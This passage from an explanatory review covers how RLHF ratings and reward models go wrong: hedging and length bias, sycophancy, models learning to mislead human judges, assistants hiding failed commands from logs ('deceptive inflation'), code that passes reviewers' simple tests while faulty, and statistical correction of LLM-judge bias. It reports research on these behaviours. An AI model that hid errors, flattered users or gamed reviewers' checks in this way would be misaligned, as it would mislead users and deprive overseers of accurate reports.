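Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, so training on these scores would teach a language model to state wrong answers confidently.

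Some reward models favoured longer answers and others favoured shorter ones. The researchers had a language model expand correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model could not tell right solutions from wrong ones at normal length, but often picked the right one once it was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

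Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from its internal representation of an answer. This did not work for sycophancy, because anything they removed to stop the model rewarding agreement with wrong suggestions also made it less likely to reward agreement with right ones.

Some of these faults come from the reward model rather than the raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each kind of change, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The choices of preference models, which include reward models and language models used as judges, differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. For jargon and vagueness, reward models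 differed from the majority more than half the time. Language models used as judges chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

Differences between groups of people can also pass into the reward. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train reward models under fairness constraints and prove that the fairness carries over to the language model. But their constraints compare how well the reward model matches the ratings in each group, so they cannot reveal errors in the ratings themselves.

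Users like sycophantic answers even when the advice is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, half of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic answers felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends, yet they rated the answers about 9% higher in quality. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Training a model on such ratings would reward advice that makes conflicts harder to repair.

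### Persuasion without correctness

Ratings might also teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) for two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing short programs. People approved the trained model's answers about stories 6 to 9 percentage points more often than before training and its programs 14 points more often, but the share that was correct barely changed. The share of incorrect work that people approved rose by 24 points on stories, with a reward model built for the task, and by 18 points on programs.

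The result for stories is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward model never received the story. The language model received only the beginning, which did not contain the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Neither model could learn to favour the truth, so only a plausible argument could earn a high reward. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training against a general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

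They did not repeat the experiment with human judges or retest the reward model built for the task. They found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, which may have inflated that result too. They still think training on approval can encourage a model to mislead people. Their results suggest that the danger depends on whether the model can find the right answer and whether the reward can distinguish it from wrong ones.

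### When raters see only part of what happened

A rater often has less information than the model, whereas in most of the decisions discussed so far, the person had information that the model lacked. For example, an AI assistant may run dozens of commands on a computer and show the user only a short log. The user's rating then depends on what they imagine the assistant did.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case mathematically. Let s be what really happened, o what the rater saw, and G(s) the true value of what happened. The rater forms a belief about s from o, and with enough comparisons the reward model learns

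G_obs = the average of G(s) under the rater's belief, given o

Suppose an assistant is installing a program, and half of its attempts fail. With invented values, a success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, and a failure that the assistant hides is worth −5, because the user finds out too late. Doing nothing is worth 0. An assistant that reports its errors averages 2, and one that hides them averages 0.5. But a hidden failure leaves an empty log. If a rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, and a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing, the rater will value the log at −0.5. Hiding errors then appears to average 2.75, so training favours it. The rater would score honest reporting higher only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 40%.

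Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault, overjustification, occurs when a model wastes effort on making good work visible. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious rater may think the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to produce long logs that the user would prefer not to read. The main theorem applies when the same events always look the same to the rater. If training on partial views then selects a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

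A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for some of this. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that allowed for the raters' beliefs found it three times, once by luck. But a second theorem shows that ratings can leave the true values undetermined even when the raters' beliefs are known. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, a developer can learn only an average of the two cases' values from the ratings, however many are collected.

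Later work has tried to make this approach practical. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating each rating as a judgment of the behaviour the rater believed had occurred. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and raters approved because they thought it was grasping the ball. Their approval is good evidence that they value grasping, but not that they value hovering. Raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities also matter. In a study reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), changing such beliefs changed which of the agent's actions people preferred.

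Another remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants, one on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome had been revealed, such as whether a television had the required resolution. A language model supplied the ratings during training. The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

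| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Participants who regretted their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings. In one case, the first assistant falsely said that two products had the required resolution, while the second said that none did.

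### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Many organisations ask a person to check a model's answers before using them. Suppose 80% of the answers are correct, and the reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. An approved answer is then correct 92% of the time. Now suppose training on ratings has replaced obvious mistakes with ones the reviewer is less likely to notice, so the reviewer approves 70% of the wrong answers. An approved answer is now correct only 84% of the time, compared with 80% without any review. The reviewer is as careful as before but tends to miss the same mistakes as the raters, and combining two judgments cannot remove an error that is fully present in both.

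A human reviewer can catch faults that the reward model added. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study often rejected the jargon and vagueness that reward models favoured. They would be less help against flattery, which they favoured about as much as the reward models did. Replacing the reviewer with a language model could make this problem worse, because the language-model judges favoured flattery even more. Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models' scores were weakly correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models' writing, so a judge may favour a familiar style.

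Liang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that different information helps. The same people rated the same conversation twice, and learning the outcome cut the first assistant's average rating by more than a point. The forum members in Cheng and colleagues' study had a different advantage, because they had no stake in the conflict. They had judged the writers to be in the wrong, while people given flattering advice about their own conflicts tended to rate it highly.

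Extra information helps only if the reviewer can use it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the people judging answers about stories had the full text, which the reward model lacked, but they still approved more wrong answers after the language model was trained. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the judges had three minutes. Despite the criticism of the training method, the result still shows that a persuasive argument can easily mislead someone who has the evidence but no time to read it.

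To catch a model's errors, reviewers' tools and expertise also have to check for something other than what the training rewarded. The students who reviewed the programs had experience in Python and could run the code on their own tests. In a pilot study, such reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the reviewers' tests too. A reviewer with a large set of difficult tests would have been much more likely to catch them. For the same reason, a hospital that trains a model on quick ratings by its doctors would learn more by comparing the model's advice with patients' later health than by asking another doctor for a quick opinion.

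### Strong models with weak supervisors

The raters' limits matter less if a capable model can see past their mistakes. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small language model as the supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2. They measured success as the share of the gap that the student closed:

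gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the student trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half on standard language tasks, and more when the training let it keep confident answers that conflicted with the labels. It recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task a reward model performs.

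As with other kinds of labels, a language model trained on enough human ratings can often learn the right answers despite the raters' random mistakes, but it tends to learn their systematic ones. A more capable model can be better at recognising a pattern of mistakes, such as raters approving every confident wrong answer, and so better at copying it. The model avoids these mistakes only if it already has knowledge that conflicts with the ratings and the training lets it follow that knowledge instead.

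Recent results show that reward models can exaggerate tendencies in the human ratings they are trained on. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train four reward models. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because it was better in other ways. In the controlled pairs, the features tested had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models apparently gave too much weight to weak signs of quality. Further training on examples where the raters' apparent favourite was the losing answer reduced the models' disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

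### Correcting automated ratings with expert labels

Companies often use a language model as a judge to compare systems because its scores cost very little. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that these scores alone cannot identify the best system if the judge's bias may differ between systems. Suppose chatbot A has an average score of 0.80 and chatbot B 0.75. If the judge is unbiased, A is better. If the judge overrates A's long answers by 0.12 and B's answers by 0.02, the true averages are 0.68 and 0.73, and B is better. Both situations produce the same scores, no matter how many answers are scored. For any method that uses only scores, the paper proves that there is a pair of such situations where the method picks the wrong system at least half the time in one of the two.

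A modest number of expert labels can settle the matter. The judge scores every answer, and experts rate a random sample of them. The estimate of a system's quality is

average score of all answers + average of (expert rating − score) in the sample

The second term measures the judge's bias. Ao and colleagues give typical prices of $0.01 for a score and $0.20 for an expert review. Suppose a company scores 1,000 answers from each chatbot and has experts review 100 of them, which costs $30 per chatbot. The experts' ratings average 0.12 below the scores for A and 0.02 below for B, so the estimates are 0.68 for A and 0.73 for B.

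The scores are useful even though they are biased. If expert ratings vary between answers with a standard deviation of 0.4, but the gap between rating and score varies by only 0.2, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.023. Getting the same precision from expert ratings alone would take about 310 reviews per chatbot, which would cost $62. The difference between the chatbots has a standard error of 0.032, so a lead of 0.05 for B is suggestive but not conclusive. With 400 reviews per chatbot, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.021.

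Experts' time is scarce, so a company may prefer to send them the answers that look suspicious. Ao and colleagues prove that averaging the experts' ratings of those answers can give the wrong result, even with unlimited reviews. The same reweighting that corrects for selective labels fixes this. Suppose the judge gives 1,000 answers an average score of 0.80. Experts review all 100 answers with low scores and a random tenth of the other 900. They rate the low-scoring answers 0.10 higher than the judge did, and the others 0.10 lower. Among the 190 reviewed answers, these gaps nearly cancel out, so the judge appears accurate. Counting each of the 90 randomly chosen answers ten times gives an average gap of (100 × 0.10 − 900 × 0.10) / 1,000 = −0.08, so the correct estimate is 0.72. Reweighting works only if every answer has some chance of review, which is the overlap condition again.

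One expert label can sometimes be used to evaluate several systems. If an expert records what a customer wanted, the company can use that label to check how every chatbot handled the request. Ao and colleagues show that sharing labels this way can reduce the cost of finding the best system, as can deciding whether to buy each label after seeing the scores.

The method corrects a system's average but does not show which of its unreviewed answers are wrong. It also treats the expert's rating as the truth, so if the experts are as hurried as the original raters and see the same short log, the corrected estimate will measure how much people like the answers. To measure whether the answers are right, the company would have to give its experts enough time, the full record of what the system did and, where possible, the outcome.
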